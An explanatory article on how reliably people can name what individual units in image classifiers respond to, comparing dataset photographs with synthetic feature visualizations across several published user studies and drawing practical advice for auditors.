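# How reliable are the names people give to features in vision models?

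## How people name what a unit in a vision model detects

An image classifier assigns a label to a photograph, for example "drake" to a picture of a male duck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs, so no programmer writes the rules they use. To find out whether a classifier relies on the duck or on something that usually appears beside it, auditors examine the network's internal components one at a time. Typically, the auditor picks a component that adds a lot to the score for "drake" and collects the photographs to which it responds most strongly. An annotator, often a paid worker on a crowdsourcing site, looks at the photographs, sees ducks on ponds, and writes "water". The auditor then reports that the model uses water as a shortcut for recognizing drakes.

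This example simplifies a real case. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) audited classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. For the class drake, they gave water as an example of a feature outside the bird itself. Their workers chose whether the highlighted part of each picture lay on the main object, on a separate object or in the background, and explained the choice in writing. They did not have to name the feature. The annotation covered 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended it to the other 768.

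### Units and natural exemplars

Much of the research on naming concerns convolutional networks. Such a network applies each of its small pattern detectors at every position of an image, which produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, for each detector. A unit is an internal component of a network whose response to an image is a single number, called its activation. Usually a unit is a channel averaged over all image positions, as in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021).

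The habit of naming units after the pictures that activate them comes from neuroscience. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly at edges with a certain orientation, and it became known as an edge detector. The search is much easier with an artificial network, because a researcher can run a whole dataset through it and sort the photographs by how strongly they activate a unit. The photographs at the top, which activate the unit more strongly than nearly all others, are called natural exemplars. Researchers often look at the top nine, though Singla and Feizi showed their workers five.

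However, a photograph always contains more than one thing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, you can't tell from the picture alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. The problem is worse in the duck audit, because Singla and Feizi drew the exemplars for each class only from images the model had already assigned to that class. All five drake exemplars will therefore contain whatever is common to pictures of drakes, including their surroundings.

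One remedy is a heatmap. The auditor takes the unit's grid of responses before it is averaged, stretches it to the size of the photograph and overlays it as colour. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heatmap highlights the ground, so the auditor can rule out the water and the sky. In another, it covers both a cougar and the wires around it, so it does not help the auditor choose between them.

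The top-ranked images may not show everything a unit responds to. A single unit can respond to several quite different kinds of image, as *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes, but the nine strongest photographs may all be of one kind. The dataset may also lack some images that would reveal the unit's behaviour.

### Activation maximization

A feature visualization is a synthetic image made for one unit. The usual procedure, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009 under the name activation maximization, starts from random noise. A computer works out, for every pixel, how a tiny change in its colour would change the unit's activation. It then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The network itself stays fixed throughout. In its standard form the procedure looks for the image

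x* = arg maxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

where a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on image x, and R(x) is a penalty, called the regularization term, that grows as the image departs from what the researcher is willing to accept as a picture. Each step changes the image according to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε₁ · ∂a/∂xₜ − ε₂ · ∂R/∂xₜ

where the two constants ε₁ and ε₂ set the size of the step towards higher activation and of the step towards a lower penalty. The formula is still in use: *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes the method in nearly the same terms.

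The search fails without the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made without one for a standard classifier's "bell pepper" output. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) suspect that part of the cause is how these networks shrink the image from layer to layer, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the quantities that guide the search, but they do not claim a full explanation.

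A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, which is large for noise and small for smooth surfaces. Suppose a noisy image has an activation of 30 and a penalty of 25, while a smoother one has an activation of 20 and a penalty of 5. Subtracting the penalty gives the noisy image a score of 5 and the smoother one a score of 15, so the procedure selects the smoother image even though it activates the unit less.

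Researchers have tried many other constraints, such as penalizing extreme pixel values or blurring the image a little at each step. Olah and colleagues shift, scale and rotate the image at random before each of 2,560 steps, so that only patterns that survive these small changes can build up. Others search only among the pictures that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, can produce. This method gives the most lifelike results, but makes it hard to know which parts of the picture come from the unit and which from the generator.

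Olah and colleagues arrange all these methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the image. The spectrum runs from no constraint, which produces noise, to a constraint so strict that only actual photographs pass, which produces a natural exemplar. Stronger constraints make the image more realistic, but they also increase the risk that it will combine things merely because they tend to occur together in photographs.

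Where to stop along the spectrum depends partly on what people can interpret. Nguyen and colleagues say they want to confine the search to images that a person can interpret, since other images don't help us understand the unit. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularization a "pre-interpretation", meaning a first interpretation of the network made before any viewer sees the image.

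*Feature Visualization*, an essay on the method by Explainable Intelligent Systems, notes that researchers repeatedly adjusted their procedures and kept the changes that made the images more intelligible. This is reasonable for exploration, but it means that a legible image cannot confirm that the unit detects something legible, because researchers chose the procedure for producing legible images. The essay adds that nobody has shown the discarded fine-grained patterns to be irrelevant to how classifiers handle ordinary photographs. For an auditor, the clarity of a synthetic image is therefore weak evidence about the unit.

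### The original case for and against synthetic images

According to Olah and colleagues, the reason to synthesize images instead of choosing them from a dataset is that optimization separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies those causes. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a dog's eye. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces in photographs, so natural exemplars will look much the same whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. A synthetic image starts from noise, and a face should appear in it only if adding a face raises the activation. Similarly, in the duck example, the synthetic image for a unit that responds only to water should show ripples and no bird.

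The argument depends on the penalty being neutral, which a strong image prior does not guarantee. It also concerns only what causes a unit to activate, not whether the image shows everything the unit detects. Olah and colleagues themselves warn that a single synthetic image may show only one facet of a unit. In their example, the image suggests the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they forced the procedure to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. Photographs from the dataset supported this description, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Both kinds of picture were needed to arrive at the name. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that photographs have an advantage, since a dataset contains images that activate the unit weakly or moderately as well as those that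 activate it most strongly.

The best-known doubts come from an older paper, Kriegeskorte (2015), which reviewed neural networks as models of biological vision. Kriegeskorte accepted that pictures of what activates a unit support the idea that units respond to natural image features, but added several caveats. A unit deep in a network does not compare the image with a template, so no single template can describe it. The units shown had been chosen because they fitted a theory that units are interpretable, and such units "may be the exception rather than the rule". It was also unclear whether the network needed them, since combinations of many weakly active units could carry the important information. Kriegeskorte also warned that calling a unit an eye detector or a face detector may make it sound more categorical than it is.

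He was writing about a technique for marking the parts of a real photograph that drove a unit, but the objection also applies to activation maximization. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) apply it to the attractive synthetic images in publications. Zimmermann and colleagues add a mathematical version of the objection, that knowing where a function reaches its maximum is not the same as knowing the function.

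The two sides disagree less than it may seem. Olah and colleagues were defending what one picture can show about one unit. Kriegeskorte mainly worried about which units get their pictures published, and whether those units do anything important. Even if a synthetic image perfectly isolated the cause of a unit's response, the unit could still be an oddity that the classifier barely uses. Neither side measured how well people understand a unit after seeing the pictures, though experiments have since tested this.

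### Four claims in one conclusion

The statement "The model uses water as a shortcut for drakes" contains four claims, each of which can be false while the others are true.

1. The picture shows what drives the unit. The photographs may share reeds, daylight and ducks as well as water, and any of these could be responsible for the activation.
2. The name describes the unit's behaviour. Water may well drive the unit in these photographs, while in others the unit responds just as strongly to brushed metal, or hardly responds to a waterfall.
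3. The model's prediction depends on the unit. The unit may respond to water reliably and have almost no influence on the score for "drake".
4. The named thing is spurious for the class. Water is no part of a duck, but it is certainly part of what the label "lakeside" refers to.

Looking at pictures cannot show whether the prediction depends on the unit, because that depends on how the rest of the network uses it. For units in the last layer before the output, there is a simple first estimate. The classifier computes the score for each class by multiplying every unit's activation by a weight and adding the results. Singla and Feizi therefore rank units by their average activation on the images that the model assigns to a class, multiplied by the weight for that class. A unit with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 point to the score for "drake", on average. If "drake" typically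 beats the next class by 10 points, the model would usually give the same answer without the unit.

Whether water is a spurious feature depends on the label. Singla and Feizi define core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that are likely to occur with the object but are not part of it. In their formal version, the spurious features of an image carry no further information about the label once the core features are known. For example, someone who has already recognized the drake's head and plumage learns nothing more about the class from the pond. They call even this version incomplete, because other factors can link the features.

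The wording of a definition affects how people label a feature. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi told workers that a feature was spurious if one could remove it without changing the object's label. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. Singla and Feizi then changed the definition to ask about parts of the object, which made limbs core even though the network was the same. A shortcut is a spurious feature that the model relies on for its prediction, so a feature can be spurious without being a shortcut.

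### Precision, recall and the forced-choice task

A name such as "water" is a prediction about which images will activate the unit, and two percentages measure how good that prediction is. Calculating either one requires a threshold, the activation above which the unit counts as active.

Precision is the share of the images above the threshold that show the named thing. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured it as part of the naming task. They showed workers the 60 images that activated a unit most, showing only the regions the unit responded to. Workers described the common theme in their own words, then marked the images that did not fit it. If a worker writes "water" and marks 15 of the 60 images, the precision is 45 out of 60, or 75%. To catch careless work, the researchers added three images that clearly did not belong, and workers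 had to mark these before they could submit an answer.

Recall is the share of images showing the named thing that activate the unit above the threshold. Suppose that 200 photographs in a dataset activate a unit above the threshold and 180 of them show water, which gives a precision of 90%. If the dataset contains 1,200 photographs of water, the recall is 180 out of 1,200, or 15%. The name "water" is far too broad, and something like "ripples around a floating object" might be more accurate. An annotator who sees only the images that activate the unit most strongly cannot notice this, because they never see the other 1,020 photographs of water.

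The forced-choice task doesn't use names. In the version by Borowski and colleagues, a participant sees reference images that convey what a unit responds to, and picks which of two photographs, called query images, activates the unit strongly. Guessing gives 50% correct, so a score of 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The researchers took the query images from the extremes of the unit's range to give participants the best possible chance. A high score therefore means that people can tell images that activate the unit very strongly from images that activate it very weakly, but the test doesn't measure how well they would do with the many photographs in between.

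## Whether to show annotators synthetic images or photographs

Before an annotator can name a unit, an auditor has to choose which pictures to show them. Olah and colleagues had favored synthetic images, arguing that they separate what drives a unit from what merely accompanies it. Borowski and colleagues tested this with people, using photographs as a baseline that they expected the synthetic images to beat, but the photographs did better. Larger experiments have since repeated the result. They also found that people learn much less about a unit from either kind of picture than the first scores suggested.

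### One trial of the experiment

The network was InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Researchers had tuned the procedure for making synthetic images mostly on this network.

Each trial shows the participant 20 images for one unit. The nine reference images on the right activate the unit strongly, and the nine on the left activate it weakly. These 18 are either all synthetic or all photographs. The two query images in the centre are always photographs. The participant clicks on the one that seems more likely to activate the unit strongly, with no time limit, and then finds out whether the choice was right.

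If the unit responds to water, the participant might see ponds and harbours on the right, bookshelves and carpets on the left, and a canal and a wardrobe to choose between in the centre. Borowski and colleagues explain on the study's website that the task is to choose the central image that is more similar to those on the right. The participant does not have to name the similarity.

The researchers generated the synthetic references using the procedure of Olah and colleagues, with an extra term that rewards differences among the nine images. For the weakly activating set, the researchers reversed the search so that it lowered the activation.

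The photographs came from the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each unit, the researchers divided the photographs that activated it most into groups and showed each participant one from each group, so that different people saw different pictures for the same unit. A programming error limited the selection to the top 110 photographs instead of the intended 200. The strongly activating query image came from ranks 91 to 110, still within the top 0.25% of the dataset, and the weakly activating one came from the bottom 20.

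The experiment had two safeguards. In some trials participants saw no reference images, which showed how well they could do from the query images alone. In others, one query image was a copy of a reference image, so that anyone paying attention would answer correctly. The ten participants in the first experiment got only 2 of 180 such trials wrong.

### What the laboratory experiments found

All ten of those participants were familiar with convolutional networks. They were tested on 45 units, 36 of them drawn at random from all depths of the network. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references (± 4 points, two standard errors), 92% with photographs (± 2), and close to 50% with no references. Both kinds of picture helped a lot, but people made fewer than half as many mistakes with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. The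 advantage of photographs held at most depths.

The second experiment had 23 participants and 80 units. With the same layout of nine strong and nine weak references, participants scored 91% with photographs, almost the same as in the first experiment, and 72% with synthetic images, ten points lower than before.

Ten of the 23 participants were experts and 13 were lay people. Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44), and both groups did better with photographs. This result gives an auditor no reason to pay for specialists just to view the images, though a comparison of ten people with 13 could easily miss a modest difference.

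The first experiment also addressed Kriegeskorte's worry that researchers publish pictures only of unusually interpretable units. The researchers hand-picked nine of the 45 units because their synthetic images looked easy to understand. Scores were slightly higher on these than on the random units, but the difference was not significant for synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). A small effect appeared when the researchers pooled the two kinds of reference (p = 0.035). They concluded that hand-picking matters little, but this answers only part of Kriegeskorte's objection, since the task can't show whether the network depends on the units that people find easy to understand.

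Results varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. Participants found a unit easy when its pictures showed a clear shape or part of an object, and hard when the reference images looked unlike one another. For one unit, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic images and nine with photographs, while for another these numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few to rank units reliably, but these cases suggest that a second kind of picture can sometimes help where the first fails.

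When Borowski and colleagues looked through the pictures for individual units, they were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and wrote that "the reasons for this are unclear to us". Some participants evidently picked up on a resemblance that the researchers could not identify. This is the most awkward finding for anyone who wants to name features, because it means a person can predict a unit's response without being able to name what it responds to.

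### How many reference images, and of which kind

Some publications present a unit with one strongly activating image, others show several, and a few add images that activate the unit weakly. The second experiment compared four layouts, which showed either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without an equal number of weakly activating ones.

Participants scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images in all four layouts. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 73% with a photograph and 64% or 65% with a synthetic image (the paper gives both figures). Showing more images raised scores, as did including weakly activating ones. From the smallest layout to the largest, scores rose by 18 points for photographs but only seven or eight for synthetic images.

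A likely reason for the difference is that photographs vary in ways that help the viewer. If one picture shows a duck among reeds in a pond, and the others show canals, harbours and flooded fields, the viewer can rule out the duck and the reeds as what the unit responds to. The same procedure produces all nine synthetic images of a unit, so they look much alike, even with a term that rewards variety. Borowski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

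The weakly activating images helped participants partly by letting them choose by elimination, which has little to do with naming. Several said that when they could recognize the weakly activating query image, the other had to be the answer. Someone who chooses this way may know what leaves the unit inactive without knowing what activates it. Weakly activating images can also help an annotator see that a name is incomplete. If the strongly activating photographs all show water, and so do some of the weakly activating ones, "water" cannot be the whole answer.

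### The replication online

Auditors usually recruit annotators on crowdsourcing sites, where people have less practice and less reason to concentrate than in a laboratory. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether the laboratory result would hold online before they ran a different experiment there. They recruited 130 participants for each kind of reference image, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original one. Each participant saw only synthetic images or only photographs, and completed two practice trials and then nine main trials. The researchers excluded anyone who failed the obvious trials or finished implausibly fast.

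Online participants scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, each ± 3 points. The researchers calculated that this difference was about twice as large as in the laboratory. The online version used units from only one of the four kinds of branch in InceptionV1, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the laboratory scores. Even so, moving online seems to have lowered scores much more with synthetic images than with photographs.

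The table compares the scores, and its last two columns correct them for lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess, the share of trials in which they know it is twice the score minus 100%, so a score of 82% becomes 64%.

| Experiment | Participants | Score, synthetic | Score, photographs | Known, synthetic | Known, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 | 82% | 92% | 64% | 84% |
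| Same study, second experiment, same layout | 23 | 72% | 91% | 44% | 82% |
| Same study, second experiment, one strong reference | 23 | 64–65% | 73% | 28–30% | 46% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, online replication | 130 per condition | 65% | 84% | 30% | 68% |

The assumption is crude because people often have a hunch that is more accurate than a guess, but the last columns give a better sense of how much an online participant learns from nine synthetic images.

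### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

Because the query images are photographs, participants given photographs as references only have to compare photographs with each other, while those given synthetic images have to work out how an oddly coloured pattern would look in a real scene. The experiment might therefore measure how similar the references look to the queries rather than how much participants can learn from them about the unit.

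Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural images. They add that supporters of synthetic images consider it an advantage that these images don't have to look like photographs, because this is supposed to show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, this precision should have helped people predict responses to photographs, but it did not.

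The reply is sound for an audit, since the classifier will be sorting photographs and the auditor wants to know what it does with them. But it doesn't answer one version of the objection. Suppose the reference images show ducks on ponds, and the participant has to choose between two query images, another duck on a pond and a bus. Anyone will choose the duck, whether the unit responds to the bird, the water or the reeds. So the participant gets full marks, but an annotator looking at the same photographs could still write down the wrong name.

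In preparing their later experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues checked how often the reference photographs had the same ImageNet label as the query image, and found that the overlap was low. Participants therefore could not simply have matched ducks with ducks, although photographs with different labels can still share a background. Participants had to judge which part of a photograph matters to the unit, and they did about equally well with photographs and synthetic images. Photographs are therefore clearly better for showing which images will activate a unit, but not for showing what in those images activates it.

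According to Borowski and colleagues, the synthetic images also almost always activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Units never come near that level in ordinary use, so a synthetic image may be a poor guide to what a unit responds to at its usual levels of activation.

The researchers tried to remove the difference by stopping the search as soon as a synthetic image activated the unit as strongly as the photographs. The resulting images looked no more natural, had much less contrast, and contained hardly anything recognizable. The features that make a synthetic image legible seem to emerge only when the search goes far beyond the range of real photographs.

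### Nine networks

All these results come from one network, which was already old when Borowski and colleagues used it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the same task on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, three versions of ResNet-50 and two of ViT-B, a vision transformer. One ResNet-50 and one ViT-B had learned through CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions, from 400 million images instead of the million or so in ImageNet.

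The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people for each unit. Including some additional tests, the study collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units from over 1,900 people. Only 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks, even though the researchers had admitted only experienced workers with an approval rate of at least 99%. They rejected people who failed the obvious trials, rushed through the task or nearly always clicked on the same position. Some rejected responses came from people who had simply taken part twice, but an auditor who pays for names online should still budget for discarding a large share of them.

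With photographs, participants scored about 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice, so it could have missed smaller differences. Participants scored lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than for GoogLeNet.

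The networks' accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to about 85%. Accuracy made no difference to people's scores with photographs, but with synthetic images people tended to do worse on the more accurate networks.

Synthetic images should work best for a ResNet-50 trained to be adversarially robust, which means that small, deliberately misleading changes to an image are less likely to alter its answer. Such a network should be less sensitive to the fine-grained noise that spoils synthetic images, so its images should be clearer. With synthetic images, participants scored substantially higher for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one, and higher than for any other network except GoogLeNet, but photographs still helped them far more.

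The usual settings for making synthetic images suit GoogLeNet, but Zimmermann and colleagues found that they transfer poorly to other networks. The best values can differ even between two units in the same layer, so the researchers adjusted two of the most important settings separately for each unit. The search ran for at least 2,500 steps and stopped only when progress had levelled off. They also made the nine images as varied as possible while requiring that they activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photograph. These steps make it less likely that the synthetic images for the other networks were badly made, although the researchers acknowledge that they could not revisit every choice in the procedure.

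It also increased the computation needed to make the images. Making them for 100 units of one network typically took 25 graphics cards about 12 hours. The researchers only had to run the dataset through the network once to find the photographs.

There were no synthetic images for the two vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another, and the usual procedure does not produce coherent pictures for them. Another group had published a method that does, but Zimmermann and colleagues noticed that one of its steps adds large amounts of noise to the image, so the method in effect searches at random for something that activates the unit. When they removed the step or reduced the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again, so they decided they could not justify using the method. The comparison between photographs and synthetic images therefore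 covers seven networks, none of them a transformer.

The study found little that would help an auditor predict which units people will understand. In most of the networks, a unit's depth did not predict how well people did. The exceptions were the two networks trained with CLIP, where people understood later layers better (a rank correlation of 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the transformer, with 1 being a perfect match). The study also found no reliable relationship between how well people did and whether a unit responds to one small area of the image or to few images.

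### Query images that are less extreme

So far, every query image had come from the extremes of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme query images for two of the networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained with CLIP. They took these images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations and kept the reference images the same.

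Many photographs can activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. In a dataset of a million, 10,000 do. The number rises to 50,000 at the 95th percentile and 150,000 at the 85th, though a photograph at the 85th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than most do.

With photographs as references, Zimmermann and colleagues report a drastic drop in accuracy from the easiest task to the 99th percentile, and further drops at the 95th and 85th. They give the scores only in a chart. With synthetic references, people were already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. The researchers did not test harder versions with synthetic images because scores had been fairly low even on the easiest task.

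A name based on the top nine photographs may fit them perfectly and still give little information about the tens of thousands of others that also activate the unit. For an auditor, this matters more than whether synthetic images or photographs work better.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the harder task was fair by plotting the activations of 15 randomly chosen units. The task would be unfair if each unit behaved one way for its very strongest images and another way for the rest, because the references would then illustrate the wrong behaviour. Each plot had a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no second peak at the highest activations. They concluded that the harder query images reflect the same behaviour as the easier ones.

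That conclusion goes further than the plots allow. If a unit responded to dog fur and, slightly less, to carpets, its activations could still form one smooth hump, and a participant whose references showed only dogs could not know that a carpet was the right answer. The 15 units also came from GoogLeNet, while the harder task used the two ResNets. If people fail because units respond to more than one kind of thing, the result is just as troubling for an audit, because the top photographs leave out part of what the unit responds to.

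An auditor also can't avoid the problem by keeping only the units that people find easy. Nearly every unit became harder to understand as the query images became less extreme, but the size of the drop was only weakly related to the unit's score in the easiest version of the task. Some units that almost everyone understood with the most extreme images became obscure when the images were only slightly less extreme.

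### Newer kinds of synthetic image

The synthetic images in all these experiments came from the method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017, or from a version adapted to other networks. Borowski and colleagues left open whether their result would hold for other methods. At least two later methods were published with user studies.

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, set out to make legible images for large modern networks, including vision transformers. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. When the researchers applied the older method to a vision transformer, the resulting images had far more fine-grained detail than photographs do. Their own method, called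 MACO, fixes the magnitudes at the average for real photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = arg max_φ E[ a( τ( F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)) ) ) ]

Here r stands for the fixed magnitudes and φ for the phases. F⁻¹ turns the waves back into a picture, and τ takes a random crop and adds some noise. The unit's activation is a, as before, and E is the average over many random crops. The method varies phase because people in experiments recognized objects mainly by phase and much less by magnitude. Because the magnitudes cannot change, the search cannot fill the picture with fine noise, and the method needs no separate penalty.

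The user study had 191 participants in four groups. One group saw images made with the older method, and another saw no images. The other two saw MACO images, one with a mask that hides unimportant areas and one without. The task resembled the one in the occlusion experiment. No group saw photographs, so the study can compare MACO with the older method but can't show whether an annotator would do better with MACO images than with photographs.

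*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever in it activates the unit. Apart from random crops and noise, the procedure looks for

x* = arg maxₓ [ a(x) − λ · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ]

where x₀ is the original photograph and h(x) is the pattern of activity that an image produces in a chosen layer of the network. The second term is large when the network processes the altered image differently from the original, and λ sets how much this counts. If λ is zero, the search may change the picture beyond recognition. If it is too large, hardly anything changes. The choice of layer matters too. With an early layer, the changes are concentrated on details already in the photograph, while a very deep layer allows the search to invent things.

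This method helps annotators by keeping each picture close to a real scene. In the duck example, the ripples might become more pronounced while the bird stayed the same. But the method can also mislead. When the researchers accentuated the class "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. To address this, they use a mask that shows the changes only where the original photograph already activated the unit. They set the mask's strength by comparing the photograph with many others, so the mask can hide the whole picture if the unit's feature is absent.

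*Feature Accentuation* also reports an experiment with people, which is closer to Borowski and colleagues' experiment than the MACO study is. It compares accentuated images with the photographs that most strongly activate individual units in one layer of InceptionV1, and participants choose between two images. Because accentuation starts from a photograph, a good result would support showing annotators an exaggerated copy next to the original, but not replacing photographs with images made from noise.

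### What to show an annotator

Photographs should be the default. They worked better than synthetic images in the laboratory and online, with experts and lay people, and in all seven networks where researchers compared the two. They are also much easier to find. Annotators need more than one photograph, and nine worked considerably better.

The annotator should also see photographs that activate the unit weakly. In the experiments these came from the whole dataset, but for an audit of one class it makes sense to add some from that class. Photographs of drakes that barely activate the supposed water unit test the name much better than photographs of wardrobes do. If several of the drake photographs show a bird on open water, the annotator has to look for a narrower description. Borowski and colleagues measured activation at a point in the network where it can be negative, so the bottom of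 the range was clear. Where a unit's activation cannot fall below zero, many photographs may tie for the lowest value, and the auditor should pick among them at random.

Most of the experiments don't show annotators photographs from between the extremes. An auditor could add a few from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, and label each group with its place in the range. The annotator could then write a name that fits the strongest photographs and say how far down the range it still applies. No experiment described here has tested whether this leads to better names. Zimmermann and colleagues varied only the query images and kept the references at the extremes, but their results show that people who see only the extremes are poor at judging the images in between.

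It also helps to give each annotator different photographs from the same ranks, as Borowski and colleagues did with their participants. If one annotator writes "water" and another writes "reeds", the disagreement may come from the choice of photographs, and the auditor can show each of them the other's photographs.

Synthetic images are best kept as a supplement for units whose photographs seem to have nothing in common. In the laboratory, people understood at least one unit far better from synthetic images. On average, though, adding them to photographs brought no measurable gain in the occlusion experiment, so there is little reason to generate them for every unit. Annotators who see them should see the photographs first, and should know that the synthetic images activate the unit far more strongly than any photograph would.

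## Whether a synthetic image isolates what drives a unit

Photographs are a better guide than synthetic images to which images will activate a unit, but an annotator also has to know what in those images activates it. The main argument for synthetic images is that they show this, for example whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues illustrated the argument with units for which photographs suggest one thing and synthetic images another, with captions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Animal faces—or snouts?". If a unit responds to stripes, an annotator who sees only the photographs might write "baseball". A few examples can't show how often synthetic images help this way, or whether people draw the right conclusion from them. Zimmermann and colleagues designed an experiment to find out, partly in response to comments from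 Olah and others on the earlier comparison with photographs.

### Predicting the effect of a patch

The experiment assumes that someone who knows what causes an effect can predict what happens when the cause is removed. If water drives a unit, then in a photograph of a duck on a pond, hiding the pond should lower the unit's activation much more than hiding the duck.

In each trial, the participant sees nine reference images for one unit and a new photograph that activates the unit strongly. Below the photograph are two copies of it, each with a square patch in a different place. The participant has to pick the copy that activates the unit more strongly. The instructions describe this as the image that a machine "favors", so participants need no knowledge of neural networks. In the training example, the reference images look like birds, and the photograph shows a bird, a dog and some water.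 One patch hides the bird and the other hides the dog, so the right answer is the copy that still shows the bird.

The patch measures 90 by 90 pixels, which is 40% of the image's width and height, or 16% of its area. Its colour is the average of the pixels it hides. For each photograph, a computer tried every possible position and kept the two that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. Participants therefore always compared the two positions with the largest difference in activation for a patch of this size.

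Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 units of InceptionV1, two at each of nine depths, with ten photographs per unit. They recruited 323 crowd workers and based the results on the 50 in each of five conditions who passed the quality checks. Workers who saw reference images had to get four practice trials in a row right, within five attempts, before they could start. They then completed 18 main trials without feedback. The two lead researchers also took the test to estimate how well a motivated person could do.

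The conditions differed only in the reference images:

| Reference images | Crowd workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Crowd workers scored significantly lower without reference images than in every other condition. Their scores with synthetic images did not differ significantly from their scores with the other kinds of reference. The results section gives 67% for synthetic images, though one version of the abstract gives 68%. The margins for crowd workers are plus or minus three or four points.

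Synthetic images did no better than photographs here, where they should have had their clearest advantage if they isolated causes in a way that people could use. Photographs supposedly mix what drives a unit with things that merely appear alongside it. Combining the two kinds of image, as many researchers do, didn't help either.

Most surprisingly, people scored no better with the blurred photographs than with ordinary ones. The researchers had left sharp only the patch that, on its own, activated the unit most, so the images showed people where to look. Apparently, seeing which part of nine pictures mattered does not help people identify the relevant feature in a new one.

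Carelessness probably doesn't explain these scores. Crowd workers spent about seven seconds on a trial with synthetic images and nine with blurred photographs, compared with four when they had no references, so they evidently studied the reference images. The two researchers, who had designed the task and saw the same query images several times, scored only one to six points higher than the workers.

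### How far a rule of thumb gets

Participants who saw synthetic images scored 67%, compared with 60% for participants with no reference images and 50% for guessing. The synthetic images therefore added only 7 percentage points, because people can partly infer the answer from the photograph and its two patches. A patch over blank sky is unlikely to matter much to any unit, and most people would expect a patch over the only animal in the picture to matter more.

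Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far such reasoning can go by scoring four fixed rules on the same trials:

- Choosing the copy in which the main object is more visible gave 63%.
- Choosing the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area also gave 63%.
- Choosing the copy whose patch hides the less eye-catching area, according to a program that predicts where people look, gave 61%.
- Choosing the copy whose patch lies further from the centre gave 49%.

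None of these rules uses any information about the unit. If one unit responded to the duck in a photograph and another to the water, a rule would give the same answer for both. The gain over the best rules is therefore the most informative figure in the experiment, because it measures how much people learned about the particular unit beyond what they could have guessed about photographs in general. For synthetic images the gain is four points, which is also the margin of error on the synthetic score. In 100 trials, someone who studied nine synthetic images for each unit would make 33 mistakes, while someone who ignored them and kept the main object visible would make 37.

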